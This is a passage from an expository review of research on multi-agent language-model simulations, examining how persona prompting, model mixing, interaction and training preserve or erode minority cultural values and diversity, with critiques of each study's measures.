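Xu and colleagues compared the most diverse simulated selection of countries with the most diverse human one at every size from 2 to 19 agents, and the simulated societies fell further behind, in relative terms, as size increased. Part of this trend may come from comparing maximums. Taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the simulated result more than the noise-free human reference, and there are 171 possible pairs of countries but only one society of all 19. The result is still discouraging for designs with as many agents as Stable Alignment.

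Using several backbones was more successful. Xu and colleagues scored all 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) ways to assign 18 models to five agents, one of each nationality. Because the agents answer independently, this required only 90 completed questionnaires, one for each pairing of model and nationality.

The most diverse mixture scored about 37.8 for diversity, 1.65 points above the best single-backbone society but still more than six points below the human reference. A more balanced mixture gained 3.18 points in diversity and 1.21 in alignment over a comparable single-backbone society. Its diversity gain was larger because it started from a less diverse society, but it may be more useful, since the agents' values became both more different from each other and closer to those of their countries.

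Xu and colleagues selected both mixtures from 1.89 million candidates by scoring answers that contain random variation, so some of the winning margin is probably luck. Testing the same mixtures on fresh answers would show how much. A developer who combines several models without first measuring which one plays each nationality best should expect a smaller gain. Mixing also leaves the prompts unchanged. An agent running on a second backbone may portray what is typical in Nigeria differently, but its prompt still instructs it to be typical.

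### Seeing the others' answers

For the interaction test, Xu and colleagues chose one backbone from each of the six families. In every round, each agent saw the other four agents' previous answers to an item, labelled by culture, and then answered the item again. Xu and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that they could consider these answers. The agents did not argue or discuss, and in their summary of the paper Xu and colleagues call this "the simplest form of interaction".

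Social identity theory, from psychology, gave some reason to expect diversity to increase, since it suggests that contact with other groups can strengthen people's identification with their own. Instead, diversity fell by an average of 1.27 points in the first round. All six societies lost diversity, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. In the later rounds, the society running on Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near its level after the first round, while many of the others kept losing diversity, with some ups and downs.

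Xu and colleagues report only total scores, so a loss of 1.27 points could mean very different things for minority values. Suppose that a society starts with a score of 28, that all items have equally long scales, and that on some items one agent stands at the opposite end from the other four. If the lone agents adopted the majority's answer on four of the 223 items, the score would fall by about 1.3 points. It would fall by the same amount if, on 36 four-point items, an agent one step away from the rest adopted their answer. The first change removes four distinct positions, while the second mostly removes small differences of opinion.

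Some of the lost diversity may have been noise. Alignment rose slightly in the first round for most societies, as it would if agents had been answering partly at random and seeing the others' answers made them more consistent. Alignment would also rise if agents moved towards answers that several countries share. Repeating the all-Chinese control after a round of exposure would help to separate the two explanations.

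The design may also exaggerate the loss, because the agents saw everyone's previous answers except their own. One of Ni and Zou's models gave in far more often under that condition. Xu and colleagues did not test a version in which agents also saw their own answers.

There is also no human control group, and people converge too when they see what others do. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares people and language-model agents in a game where players search a grid and see one another's guesses. Over 15 rounds, the average distance between people's guesses fell from 43 cells to 10, while agents that began with scattered guesses ended only 2 to 3 cells apart. People copied a neighbour 54% of the time, compared with 77% for the default agents. These rates won't transfer to values, because a good guess in this game is worth copying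 and an answer about religion is not. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that the agents in the five-culture societies converge more than realistic social influence would cause.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*. Their agents interacted freely and drew up constitutions together, and communities with more diverse values kept their values more stable. This is compatible with a general loss of diversity, because more varied societies may lose less. If so, starting with varied agents would both add diversity and reduce how much is lost later. Xu and colleagues can't confirm this, since they tested interaction with only one set of countries.

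### Voting on a budget

Xu and colleagues tested whether diversity in survey answers affects what a society decides. They used participatory budgeting, in which citizens vote on how to spend public money. The agents chose among 13 projects, one for each area of the survey, such as a religious heritage festival, a network of security cameras and language centres for immigrants. Each agent voted for four projects and repeated its vote 20 times, which gave 400 votes per society.

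Two societies ran on Claude Opus 4.7, one made up of the five countries with the lowest diversity score and the other of the five with the highest. The high-diversity society spread its votes over many more projects than the low-diversity society, which concentrated its votes on a few. The same pattern appeared with two other backbone models.

The two societies contained different countries, so this comparison does not establish that diversity broadened the vote. People in the low-diversity countries may want the same things, in which case a narrow vote would represent them correctly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results descriptive. A causal test would keep the same five countries and vary the diversity in another way, for example by letting the agents see one another's answers and comparing votes before and after, or by swapping the backbone models.

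The vote distribution can also include minority choices that a funding decision would leave out. A project that one agent supports every time gets 20 of the 400 votes, but it would probably get nothing if only the four most popular projects received money. A training pipeline that keeps only the best-rated answer works like the funding decision, so a broad vote at step 3 can still become a narrow training set at step 4.

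### Minorities within a country

A society could match the human reference exactly and still contain no minority position from within any of its five countries. The reference consists of five composite people, each of whom gives one country's majority answer to all 223 items. The prompts are also biased toward majority views, since they ask for typical values.

Because the distance compares only majority answers, the score of 44.07 does not estimate how much real people differ, and it could be too high or too low. If 90% of people in one country and 60% in another agree that children must take in a frail parent, the distance on this item is zero, and the 40% who disagree in the second country are ignored. If the shares are instead 55% and 45%, the majority answers are opposite and the distance is as large as it can be, although the two populations are almost the same.

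A measure based on the most common answers probably leaves out a lot. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's cultural value scales and found that about 80% of the variation lies within countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* likewise found that the examples people connect with a value mostly vary more within countries than between them. Neither used the World Values Survey, but Zhang and colleagues did, and people in their sample gave the most common answer only 49.98% of the time, so such a measure misses roughly half of what people said.

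Narrower personas could bring some of these positions back. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the survey's 2,012 respondents from Singapore into 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. All the groups shared the same most common answer on only 49 of 214 questions. They differed most on questions about religion, none of which had the same most common answer in every group. So a society whose agents all represent a typical Singaporean would leave out answers that are the most common among, for instance, older women or members of one religion.

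Writing such a persona is easier than getting a model to play it. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the most common answer in a group, it was right 57.4% of the time. Models were also more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for others, so the error may be largest for the groups that most need a representative. Even a persona that correctly gives its group's most common answer leaves out people who disagree, such as a woman who rejects the usual view of her age group and religion, unless a developer writes their opinions into the prompt.

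The five-culture societies do contain one kind of minority position, an answer that is usual in one country and unusual in the other four. If only the Nigerian majority takes a certain view of religious law, the Nigerian agent should express it and will be outnumbered four to one. Xu and colleagues could track such positions without running anything new. For each item with such an answer, they would check whether that country's agent gives it at the start (instantiation) and still gives it after each round (retention). Their code and data are public, so others could do this too.

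### Training one model on many people's answers

If prompts give too little diversity, a developer might first train the backbone on real people's survey answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with the same six small models. They chose 20 respondents from each of the 14 countries, none of whom were in the test, and trained each model for one pass over about 24,000 of these respondents' answers. They also trained a second version without the respondents from the United States and Australia.

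Alignment with the test respondents rose for every model, but diversity collapsed. All the trained models scored below 11 on diversity, compared with 37.9 for people, and one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.52. Most of the trained models gave little more than one answer per question, whatever persona they had. When asked about people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said they trust them somewhat, while nearly all the trained models always answered that they do not trust them very much. That answer is in the middle of the range people used, so it is rarely far from anyone's and earns partial credit as a near miss.

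Zhang and colleagues also followed the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. Their figures are more mixed than their statement that training harmed this group across all model families. When the training data covered all 14 countries, the match improved for three of the six models and got worse for the other three, by as much as 27% for Qwen2.5. It got worse for all six only when the training data left out American and Australian respondents.

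This is a warning for step 5, because the training data contained a wide range of answers and the trained models reproduced almost none of that range. The result may overstate the damage, though, because Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable answer. Under that rule, even a model that had learned precisely how opinion divides among people with a given description would give the same answer every time. Sampling from the trained models could bring the minority answers back. The rule can't explain the whole collapse, because the untrained models gave more varied answers under it, and because the trained models' answer to the trust question wasn't the most common human one. Checking the probability each trained model assigns to every option would show whether it has lost the minority answers or only ranks them lower.

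## Survey-based personas in repeated discussion

A persona can describe one real survey respondent instead of a country's typical citizen. For *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Farah Atif, Sougata Saha and Monojit Choudhury wrote roughly 1,200 such personas and had each hold about six conversations. Their study covers steps 1 and 3 of the procedure, with each conversation as a round. They did not select answers for training or change any model's weights.

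### Assigning values and reading them back

Atif and colleagues took their respondents from the World Values Survey. They measured values with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which uses ten of the survey's questions to place people on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, authority, family) to secular-rational ones (science, individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, trust, participation). Each persona was at either end or in the middle of each axis, which gives nine possible profiles.

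The prompt stated both positions and included a short biography of the respondent, covering details such as age, country, religion and work. It also gave the agent a randomly chosen communication style: persuasive or not, and receptive to other views or not. Agents from different cultures then talked in pairs about a claim related to their occupation. The 15 topics included irrigation limits for farmers, unemployment benefits and the retirement age. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B played the personas in about 4,000 conversations.

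Before each reply of at most 30 words, the agent had to infer its partner's values, judge how compelling the partner's stance was, and decide whether to adapt its own. After each conversation, a model summarized the arguments and any change in stance or values. This summary went into the agent's later prompts, so influence could build up across conversations.

Atif and colleagues used a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate the values each agent expressed in its conversations on two five-point scales. One scale runs from strongly traditional to strongly secular-rational, with "balanced" in the middle. The judge rated each agent twice, first on its first two conversations and then on all of them. An agent counts as faithful (instantiation) if the first rating fits its assigned values. Strict scoring requires a clear lean to the assigned side, while lenient scoring also accepts "balanced". An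 agent counts as drifting (a failure of retention) if the second rating differs from the first.

### Frequent failure at the start, little drift afterwards

| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Drifted later, strict | Drifted later, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

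Under strict scoring, more than half of the personas fail to express their assigned values from the start, and 2% to 7% drift later. Discussion therefore seems to do less harm here than in the societies of Xu and colleagues, which all lost diversity once agents saw one another's answers.

The drift rates probably understate how easily agents lose their values. The prompt repeats the assigned values in every conversation and tells the agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only with time and repeated engagement. The judge makes both placements in one reading, and the first two conversations, about a third of the total, count towards both. The rates also include agents that never expressed their assigned values and so couldn't lose them. If every drifting agent was faithful at first, the strict rates among faithful agents would be about 4% for GPT-4o, 9% for Gemini and 20% for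 Gemma.

The failure rates at the start, however, may be too high. Two people scored 40 conversations to check the judge. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.41 between the people and the judge. It was 0.67 between the judge and one person, and 0.35 between the judge and the other. The topics also give agents little occasion to show some of their values. For example, a devout farmer may not mention religion in thirty words about irrigation. Atif and colleagues also don't explain how a persona assigned to the middle of an axis could pass strict scoring, which treats "balanced" as a deviation.

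They ask readers to treat the percentages as approximate and to rely on the broader pattern, which is that agents often fail to express their values from the start but rarely drift from them later. If that pattern is real, shortening the discussion would preserve few minority positions. Developers would do better to test each agent before the discussion and replace those that don't express their values. But if the judge in that test fails to recognize an unusual outlook, it would discard the agents that express it.

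### Demographic details and persuasive style

Removing the biography made agents more faithful. With only the two value positions in the prompt, strict faithfulness was 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. This is probably because age, religion and country evoke a stereotype that competes with the stated values. If so, removing the biography should most help agents that represent people whose values are unusual for their group.

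The size of the gain is uncertain. Atif and colleagues ran this test on 82 personas, chosen to cover all nine profiles, and compared the results with those of the full sample. In the full sample, personas at either end of an axis were faithful more often than the comparison group, which was presumably the personas in the middle. If the 82 included a smaller share of moderates, faithfulness would have risen for that reason alone. Running the same 82 personas with their biographies would settle this. Drift also rose slightly, to between 3.7% and 8.5%, but the counts behind these percentages were only three, four and seven agents.

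A persuasive style predicted unfaithfulness more strongly than any other feature. It multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by 5.04 for GPT-4o, 3.29 for Gemini and 3.26 for Gemma. If half of the comparison group is unfaithful, an odds ratio of 5.04 means that 83% of the persuasive agents are unfaithful.

Atif and colleagues suspect that telling agents to persuade brings out a generic way of arguing that models learn in alignment training. Low receptiveness may contribute just as much to unfaithfulness. The "persuasive" style in these figures combines high persuasiveness with low receptiveness, and agents that were low on both also had about twice the odds of being unfaithful in GPT-4o and Gemini. Unreceptive agents here demand evidence and logical consistency, which a judge could easily mistake for secular-rational values in a supposedly traditional agent.

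### Moderates disappear and rare profiles grow

The common profiles did not simply grow at the expense of the rare ones, as they would have if the agents had just become more alike.

| Profile | Assigned | GPT-4o, final | Gemini 2.5 Flash, final | Gemma-4-E4B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Middle of both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

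Moderates became scarcer, and more personas ended up in the traditional, survival-oriented corner of the map. The largest group of movers was traditional personas who were assigned the middle of the survival axis but sounded survival-oriented. But four combinations that were rare among the assigned profiles also became more common with every model: secular values with each of the three positions on the survival axis, and survival values with the middle of the traditional–secular axis.

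Given the drift rates Atif and colleagues report, most of this change must have been present in the first two conversations, though they describe it as an effect of repeated interaction. With Gemini, the traditional and survival corner grew by almost 27 points while only 3.9% of agents drifted.

The topics may explain much of the movement into that corner. Many of them concern jobs, prices or benefits, and the judge's instructions define survival values in terms of economic security. A real moderate discussing unemployment benefits would probably talk about security too. Scoring real people's conversations on the same topics would show how much of the shift comes from the setup. The agents may also have become caricatures of their personas. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that prompting agents to reason more about values makes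 them more polarized and reduces variance across the population, and Atif and colleagues' agents had to reason about values before every reply.

The growth of the rare profiles could be partly noise. Suppose a fifth of all agents end up in one of the nine profiles at random. A profile that starts at 2.4% then rises to 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 11.1, or about 4.1%, and one that starts at 19.8% falls to about 18.1%. Random errors always move agents from common profiles to rare ones. They can't explain the crowded corner, because a profile that starts near 11% would stay near 11%.

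So a rare profile can become more common even if most of the agents who started with it lose it. Suppose 5 of 100 agents start with secular and survival values and 12 have them at the end. If only one of the original five is among the 12, the profile's share has more than doubled, but four of the five agents who started with it have lost it. Atif and colleagues' data are public, so others could count how many of the original holders kept the profile.

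Eleven of the twelve answers would come from agents that were supposed to hold other values, and their reasons may be the backbone model's inventions rather than the reasons that people with these values give. This weakens the argument that twelve answers teach a model more about a rare outlook than five, whoever wrote them. A profile is also much broader than a value position, since two agents can both be secular and survival-oriented and still disagree about taking in a frail parent. The growth from five answers to twelve counts as preservation only if the original agents keep expressing the position and people who hold it recognize it in the answers.

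Including too many agents with a minority value would misrepresent the population and could change how the society behaves. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents with a given value in a community of 25 agents that competed for resources. The community's survival changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. The study did not measure whether agents kept their values.

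Measuring textual variety would not have revealed these problems. Atif and colleagues compared what different speakers talked about and found an average similarity of 0.73 for people in a set of human conversations and below 0.6 for agents on all three models. By that measure, the agents were more diverse than people, even though most of them failed to express their assigned values.

### Communities with different mixes of values

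Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of values in communities of 4, 10 and 30 agents, all running on Llama-3.1-70B. They used Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, into four families. In some communities the agents' values came from one family, and in others they came from all four. Agents in control communities had no assigned values. To create a persona, the model wrote a story about an ethical dilemma and extracted the agent's values from it.

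For 25 rounds, the agents invited one another to chat. Each then proposed two rules for a shared constitution. The agents could revise their self-descriptions after an interaction, so their values were freer to change than those of Atif and colleagues' personas.

Huang and colleagues measured value stability with a short survey every five rounds, in which agents completed a sentence or chose between two principles. According to the abstract, diversity made values more stable, but extreme diversity caused instability. The results section contains no stability scores, so readers can't tell how large the benefit was or where the limit lies. The other reported outcomes show only diminishing returns. Communities with all four families had the highest combined scores for depth of conversation, quality of rules and resilience, and going from 10 to 30 agents helped less than going from 4 to 10.

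A stability score alone would not show that minority values had survived either, because an agent would score as perfectly stable if it sounded like the plain backbone model in both round 5 and round 25.

The assigned values seem to have had a modest effect on the constitutions. Huang and colleagues sorted the rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Nearly 90% were closest to Rousseau, emphasising inclusion and social harmony, when agents had no assigned values, and 80.3% were when they did. With assigned values, another 15.7% were closer to Locke, emphasising individual rights and fair procedure. At most 4% can have been closest to Hobbes, with rules about hierarchy and order, which agents who valued power and security favoured more than others did.

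### Personas written from measured values

Developers could also train a persona generator with a reward for diversity, but improving the prompts takes fewer resources. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) replaced demographic descriptions with measured values. They used the same ten survey questions as Atif and colleagues, but turned each of a respondent's answers into a sentence beginning with "You" instead of reducing all ten to two positions.

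Personas worked better when their sentences were worded to prevent unwarranted associations. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not make the agent conservative about everything else. This is especially important for minority positions, which often come in combinations a model would not predict.

The researchers had 12 models answer 35 other survey questions for ten countries and compared each country's average simulated answer with the average human one. The error, as a share of the scale's length, was 0.154 with a prompt that named only the country, 0.138 with demographic personas and 0.108 with value personas. On a ten-point scale, the error was about 1.4 points with the country-only prompt and 1.0 with value personas. Abels and colleagues show in their appendix that switching from demographic to value personas reduced the error more for Ghana (from 0.175 to 0.121)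 than for the United Kingdom (from 0.100 to 0.086).

These results concern averages, and a simulated society can match the real average even if it contains no minority. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 10, a society in which everyone answers 5 or 6 can have the same average. Abels and colleagues also found that relatively few personas were enough for most of the gain in accuracy, but a small sample can easily leave out a small minority.

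### Widening the answers without moving the average

Even with value personas, the answers were less spread out than those of people. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second factor:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · e^(β·r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's number on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and β is set to keep the average unchanged. Suppose T is 2 and a persona answers how far children are obliged to take in a frail parent, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (always).

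| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 2% | 8% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 3.78 |
| After flattening | 7% | 14% | 22% | 35% | 22% | 3.51 |
| After restoring the average (β ≈ 0.21) | 4% | 10% | 19% | 38% | 29% | 3.78 |

The rarest answer's share has doubled, and the average is unchanged. Abels and colleagues set T for each question by fitting it to human answers on the other questions. The resulting spread of answers was much closer to the spread among people.

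The method has limits in protecting minorities. An option with zero probability stays at zero. On a yes-or-no question the method changes nothing, because the average already determines both shares. The formula adjusts each persona's probabilities but preserves that persona's average, so each agent becomes less predictable while the agents' average positions move no further apart. By the standard of Murthy and colleagues' colour experiment, the population is therefore no more diverse.

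A developer could avoid the last problem by drawing one answer for each agent from the widened distribution and writing it into the agent's prompt as a fixed opinion. We don't know whether agents would keep that opinion during discussion. Abels and colleagues tested only single survey answers, so there is no evidence of how well either the value personas or the calibration would work over repeated rounds.

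### Forty rounds of debate

Other researchers have written fuller personas. *SimVBG* (2025) turns a person's survey data into a life story and reports gains on a benchmark built from the World Values Survey. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did test its personas over many rounds. It used 14 "expert" agents to each summarize one part of a respondent's survey answers, then joined the summaries into a profile. Agents with these profiles reproduced 90.78% of the answers, but the scoring accepted near misses and the profiles were based on the same answers.

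In the debates, eight of these agents and one copy of the model without a persona discussed a topic for 40 rounds. After each round, every participant rated its agreement with the topic from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues report that the agents' positions stayed highly consistent with those of the real respondents. Two other models, rather than people, judged how well the agents' statements fitted their profiles.

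Their index of distinctiveness is the distance between the agent's rating and that of the model without a persona, averaged over the 40 rounds, so it can't show whether an agent kept its position. An agent that stays 30 points away scores 30, but so does, approximately, one that starts 60 points away and moves steadily until it agrees with the model without a persona. Comparing each rating with the agent's own opening rating would distinguish the two, and the debate records already contain the necessary ratings.

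## A different model for each value position

If one backbone model gives its personas similar opinions regardless of their prompts, a developer can run each value position on a different model. In the five-culture survey experiments, the best mixture of models was only slightly more diverse than the best single model. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) reports a much larger effect on policy choices. The study covers steps 1 to 3 of the procedure, with one debate, one vote and no training.

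### One debate, seven evaluators

Each deliberation concerns three policy options. Three "champion" agents each argue for one option, criticize the other two, and answer criticism of their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings.

Each evaluator's prompt names and defines a value perspective. Three evaluators prioritize security, and the other four prioritize risk-taking, pragmatism, performance and simplicity. Sela had planned a sixth perspective, creativity, but a tie in the settings left it without an evaluator. The perspectives are outlooks on policy, and the share of any population that holds them is unknown, so a minority position here means an option that few evaluators choose.

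In the baseline, all ten agents run on Mistral-7B. In the mixed condition, each of the seven roles has its own small open model, and the champions use three of these models. Sela ran 25 baseline and 35 mixed deliberations on each of two questions, 120 in total. One question is how child welfare services should balance keeping families together against protecting children. The options are intensive family support with small caseloads, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The other question is how cities should respond to unaffordable housing, and the options are rent control, looser zoning, and more public housing.

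### Measuring agreement on a first choice

Sela's main measure is first-choice concentration. It is 0 when the votes split evenly and 100% when they are unanimous:

concentration = (votes for the most popular option − N/K) / (N − N/K)

With N = 7 evaluators and K = 3 options, N/K is about 2.33. If the vote is 4–2–1, concentration is (4 − 2.33) / (7 − 2.33) = 35.7%. Sela's printed formula rounds N/K down to 2, which would give 40%, but the values in the paper's appendix match the unrounded version. Seven votes can't split evenly three ways, so the lowest possible score is 14.3%, for a 3–2–2 vote.

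| | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Child welfare: average votes for the most popular option | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Child welfare: wins for intensive support | 25 of 25 | 32 of 35 |
| Housing: concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Housing: average votes for the most popular option | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |
| Housing: wins for public housing | 23 of 25 | 12 of 35 |

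Both drops in concentration are large and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). On child welfare, the average number of dissenting votes rose from about 1.4 to 2.5, yet the same option nearly always won. A pipeline that trained only on the winning option would therefore lose almost everything the extra models added. To keep the dissent, it would have to store each evaluator's ranking and reasons as a separate example.

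Low concentration alone does not show that the evaluators are acting on their values, because the average would be 28.8% if all seven voted at random. The housing score is lower than that, which suggests the evaluators reliably leaned in different directions. Dissent on child welfare was less stable. For instance, the performance evaluator chose intensive support in 49% of the mixed deliberations and something else in the rest, although its model, value and question never changed. Only the debate it read and the random sampling differed.

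### Does the disagreement come from the value or the model?

The single-model baseline may partly reflect Mistral-7B's preferences. As the pragmatist in the mixed condition, that model still picks the baseline's usual winner almost every time, choosing intensive support in 94% of deliberations and public housing in 91%. A baseline built on one of the other six models might have had a different winner, a different concentration or both. In Xu and colleagues' survey, single-model societies differed far more from one another than the best of them did from the best mixture, so the choice of baseline can matter more than the decision to mix. Sela changed the champions' models as well as the evaluators', so some of the effect may come from different debates.

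The three security evaluators provide the most direct test. They had the same value and read the same debates, but they ran on different models and often voted differently. On child welfare, their most common choice received only 49% of their votes. The evaluator running on Gemma2-9B consistently chose established methods, while the one running on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often based its arguments on performance. Sela takes this as further evidence that mixing models creates diversity. It does, but the disagreement can't represent a difference in values because these evaluators all had the same one.

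To see how this affects the other four evaluators, suppose two models rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly children are obliged to take in a frail parent.

| Value in the prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Family duty | 8 | 5 |
| Independence | 6 | 3 |

If the same model plays both values, the two agents are 2 points apart. If model 1 plays duty and model 2 plays independence, they are 5 points apart, but 3 of those points come from the difference between the models. If the models swap values, the agent that values duty gives a 5 and the one that values independence gives a 6, even though the agent that values duty should give the higher score.

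Sela used one fixed pairing of models and values, so the results can't separate the two effects. It gave each role to the model that used the most words typical of that role's value in a preliminary test. Models that used more of these words later tended to argue less faithfully from their values (the correlation was −0.83 on child welfare and −0.94 on housing, across only five values), although a model that already leans towards a value might be expected to represent it better.

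Sela considers testing every model with every value infeasible with this pool. It may take less work than it sounds, because evaluators only read finished debates. Thirty-five votes per saved debate would cover every combination of seven models and five values.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) did rotate models among personas, but it measured attention rather than values. Its simulated social network had 20 to 40 agents, with personas taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. With four, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. A classifier identified which of five models had written a text 92% of the time, but identified the right persona out of 43 only 33% of the time.

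*Stable Personas* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in agents' scores, both on questionnaires and in observers' ratings, and the choice of model for at most 2.6%. The two results are compatible because persona's share of the variation depends on what the prompt specifies. The personas in *Stable Personas* differed in intensity, and the scores tracked that intensity, whereas a Moltbook persona doesn't specify how many comments its posts should attract.

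Sela's prompts are in between. They state a value but leave the evaluator to work out which housing policy follows from it, and the model's own leanings can influence that step. A developer who wants a particular minority position in the data would probably do better to write the position itself into the prompt, along with the reasons people give for it.

### Weighting evaluators by how faithfully they argue

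Sela tried to separate faithful evaluators from unfaithful ones with a coherence check. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives an evaluator's written reasoning and the name and definition of its value, but not its vote. The model rates how well the reasoning follows from the value, from 0 to 1. An evaluator normally gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, and the check multiplies these points by this rating.

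This lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing. The weighting doesn't change the votes, so these figures are presumably based on weighted votes.

| Value | Child welfare: average score | Share choosing intensive support | Housing: average score | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.91 | 49% | 0.95 | Looser zoning (74%) |
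| Security (three evaluators) | 0.81 | 49% | 0.72 | Rent control (67%) |
| Risk-taking | 0.79 | 91% | 0.86 | Looser zoning (74%) |
| Simplicity | 0.61 | 57% | 0.61 | Rent control (49%) |
| Pragmatism | 0.59 | 94% | 0.63 | Public housing (91%) |

On child welfare, the evaluators with low scores tended to side with the majority. Suppose intensive support gets four of the seven votes, from the risk-taking, pragmatism and simplicity evaluators and one security evaluator. Their average scores add up to 2.80 out of a total of 5.33, so weighting the votes by score cuts the option's share from 57% to 53%.

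On housing, the two evaluators with the highest scores usually both choose looser zoning. If one security evaluator joins them, their three votes have a combined weight of 2.53 out of 5.21, and the share for looser zoning rises from 43% to 49%.

Sela explains the housing result this way, but looser zoning won only 3 of the 35 deliberations before weighting, so the explanation can't cover most of them. When the security and simplicity evaluators put rent control in the lead, the same average scores reduce its share. Part of the increase may be mechanical, because unequal weights break ties and five of the housing deliberations had ended in a tie, compared with one on child welfare. The size of the housing effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval for the increase in the winner's lead of 0.002 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

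Sela calls the general problem a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. If some models argue better than others, a system that rewards good argument gives more influence to whichever values the better models happen to play. The same would happen at the selection step of a training pipeline. A minority position played by a weak model would lose influence because the model reasons poorly, even if the people who hold the position have excellent reasons for it.

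The check may also penalize unusual combinations of views. As Sela points out, an evaluator that values security can easily support family preservation with words like "stability" and "proven", but security is harder to connect with deregulation. Someone who favours deregulation because they value security would then tend to get a low score, and a society built on typical values already leaves such people out. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave scores that correlated with Claude's at 0.74 and 0.88, but both judges could share this bias.

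Developers could avoid the trade-off by using the score only to choose models. If the simplicity evaluator argues poorly, they could try other models in that role until one argues well, while still counting every value equally.

The scores also suggest how much of the disagreement was real. Sela listed six pairs of values that should conflict. In both scenarios, the two sides disagreed and both argued faithfully in only 34.3% of cases. On housing, at least one side argued poorly in more than half the cases. These figures are rough because three of the six pairs involve creativity, which had no evaluator of its own.

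### What happened when evaluators saw criticism

The evaluators in the main experiment never saw one another's opinions. Sela had tried three designs in which evaluators reconsidered their votes, and all three designs failed.

- In the first, each evaluator read summaries of everyone else's critiques. Many switched to whichever option nobody had criticized, often one that no evaluator had originally supported.
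- In the second, each saw only the critique from an evaluator with an opposing value. A single counter-argument was often enough to make it give way, and a second round made matters worse.
- In the third, each reread its own reasoning and checked it against its value. No vote changed in ten test runs.

Sela concludes that models of this size either hold firm or give way entirely. But a vote for one of three options can hardly show anything else, because an evaluator that became less sure of its first choice but still voted for it would count as holding firm.

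*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used a finer measure with larger, newer models. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. When Qwen3.8-27B kept disagreeing after another agent had pushed back, it almost never dropped its answer, but its endorsement of its earlier statement fell from 6.74 to 5.81 on a seven-point scale. So at least one model can become less committed to a position without abandoning it.

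Qian's agents were also far more stable than Sela's. Over a whole debate, they kept their original answer in at least 92% of cases, whether the group used one model, three related models or models from three developers. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other, only 7.7% of the recipients changed their answer, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. But these agents had no assigned values and defended the answers their models already tended to give. An agent defending an unusual value against its model's tendencies may give way more easily.

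Mixing models did change how the agents talked. When Qian instructed them to stress-test each other's positions, agents in mixed pairs reported mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% when both agents ran on the same model. Much of this disagreement was about reasons. In one mixed debate, both agents rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls, but one then attacked two of the other's arguments. A developer who counted disagreements in the transcript would overestimate the range of positions in it.

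*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which agents with different positions talk directly, with no coordinator. The system measures consensus to determine when to nudge them towards compromise, and it reports any remaining disagreement to a human. The researchers have not tested it. If the models were as easily swayed as Sela's, direct contact could eliminate a minority position before the system reported any disagreement. Saving every agent's position before the first exchange would at least preserve a record of the minority position.

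### Where other experiments agree and disagree

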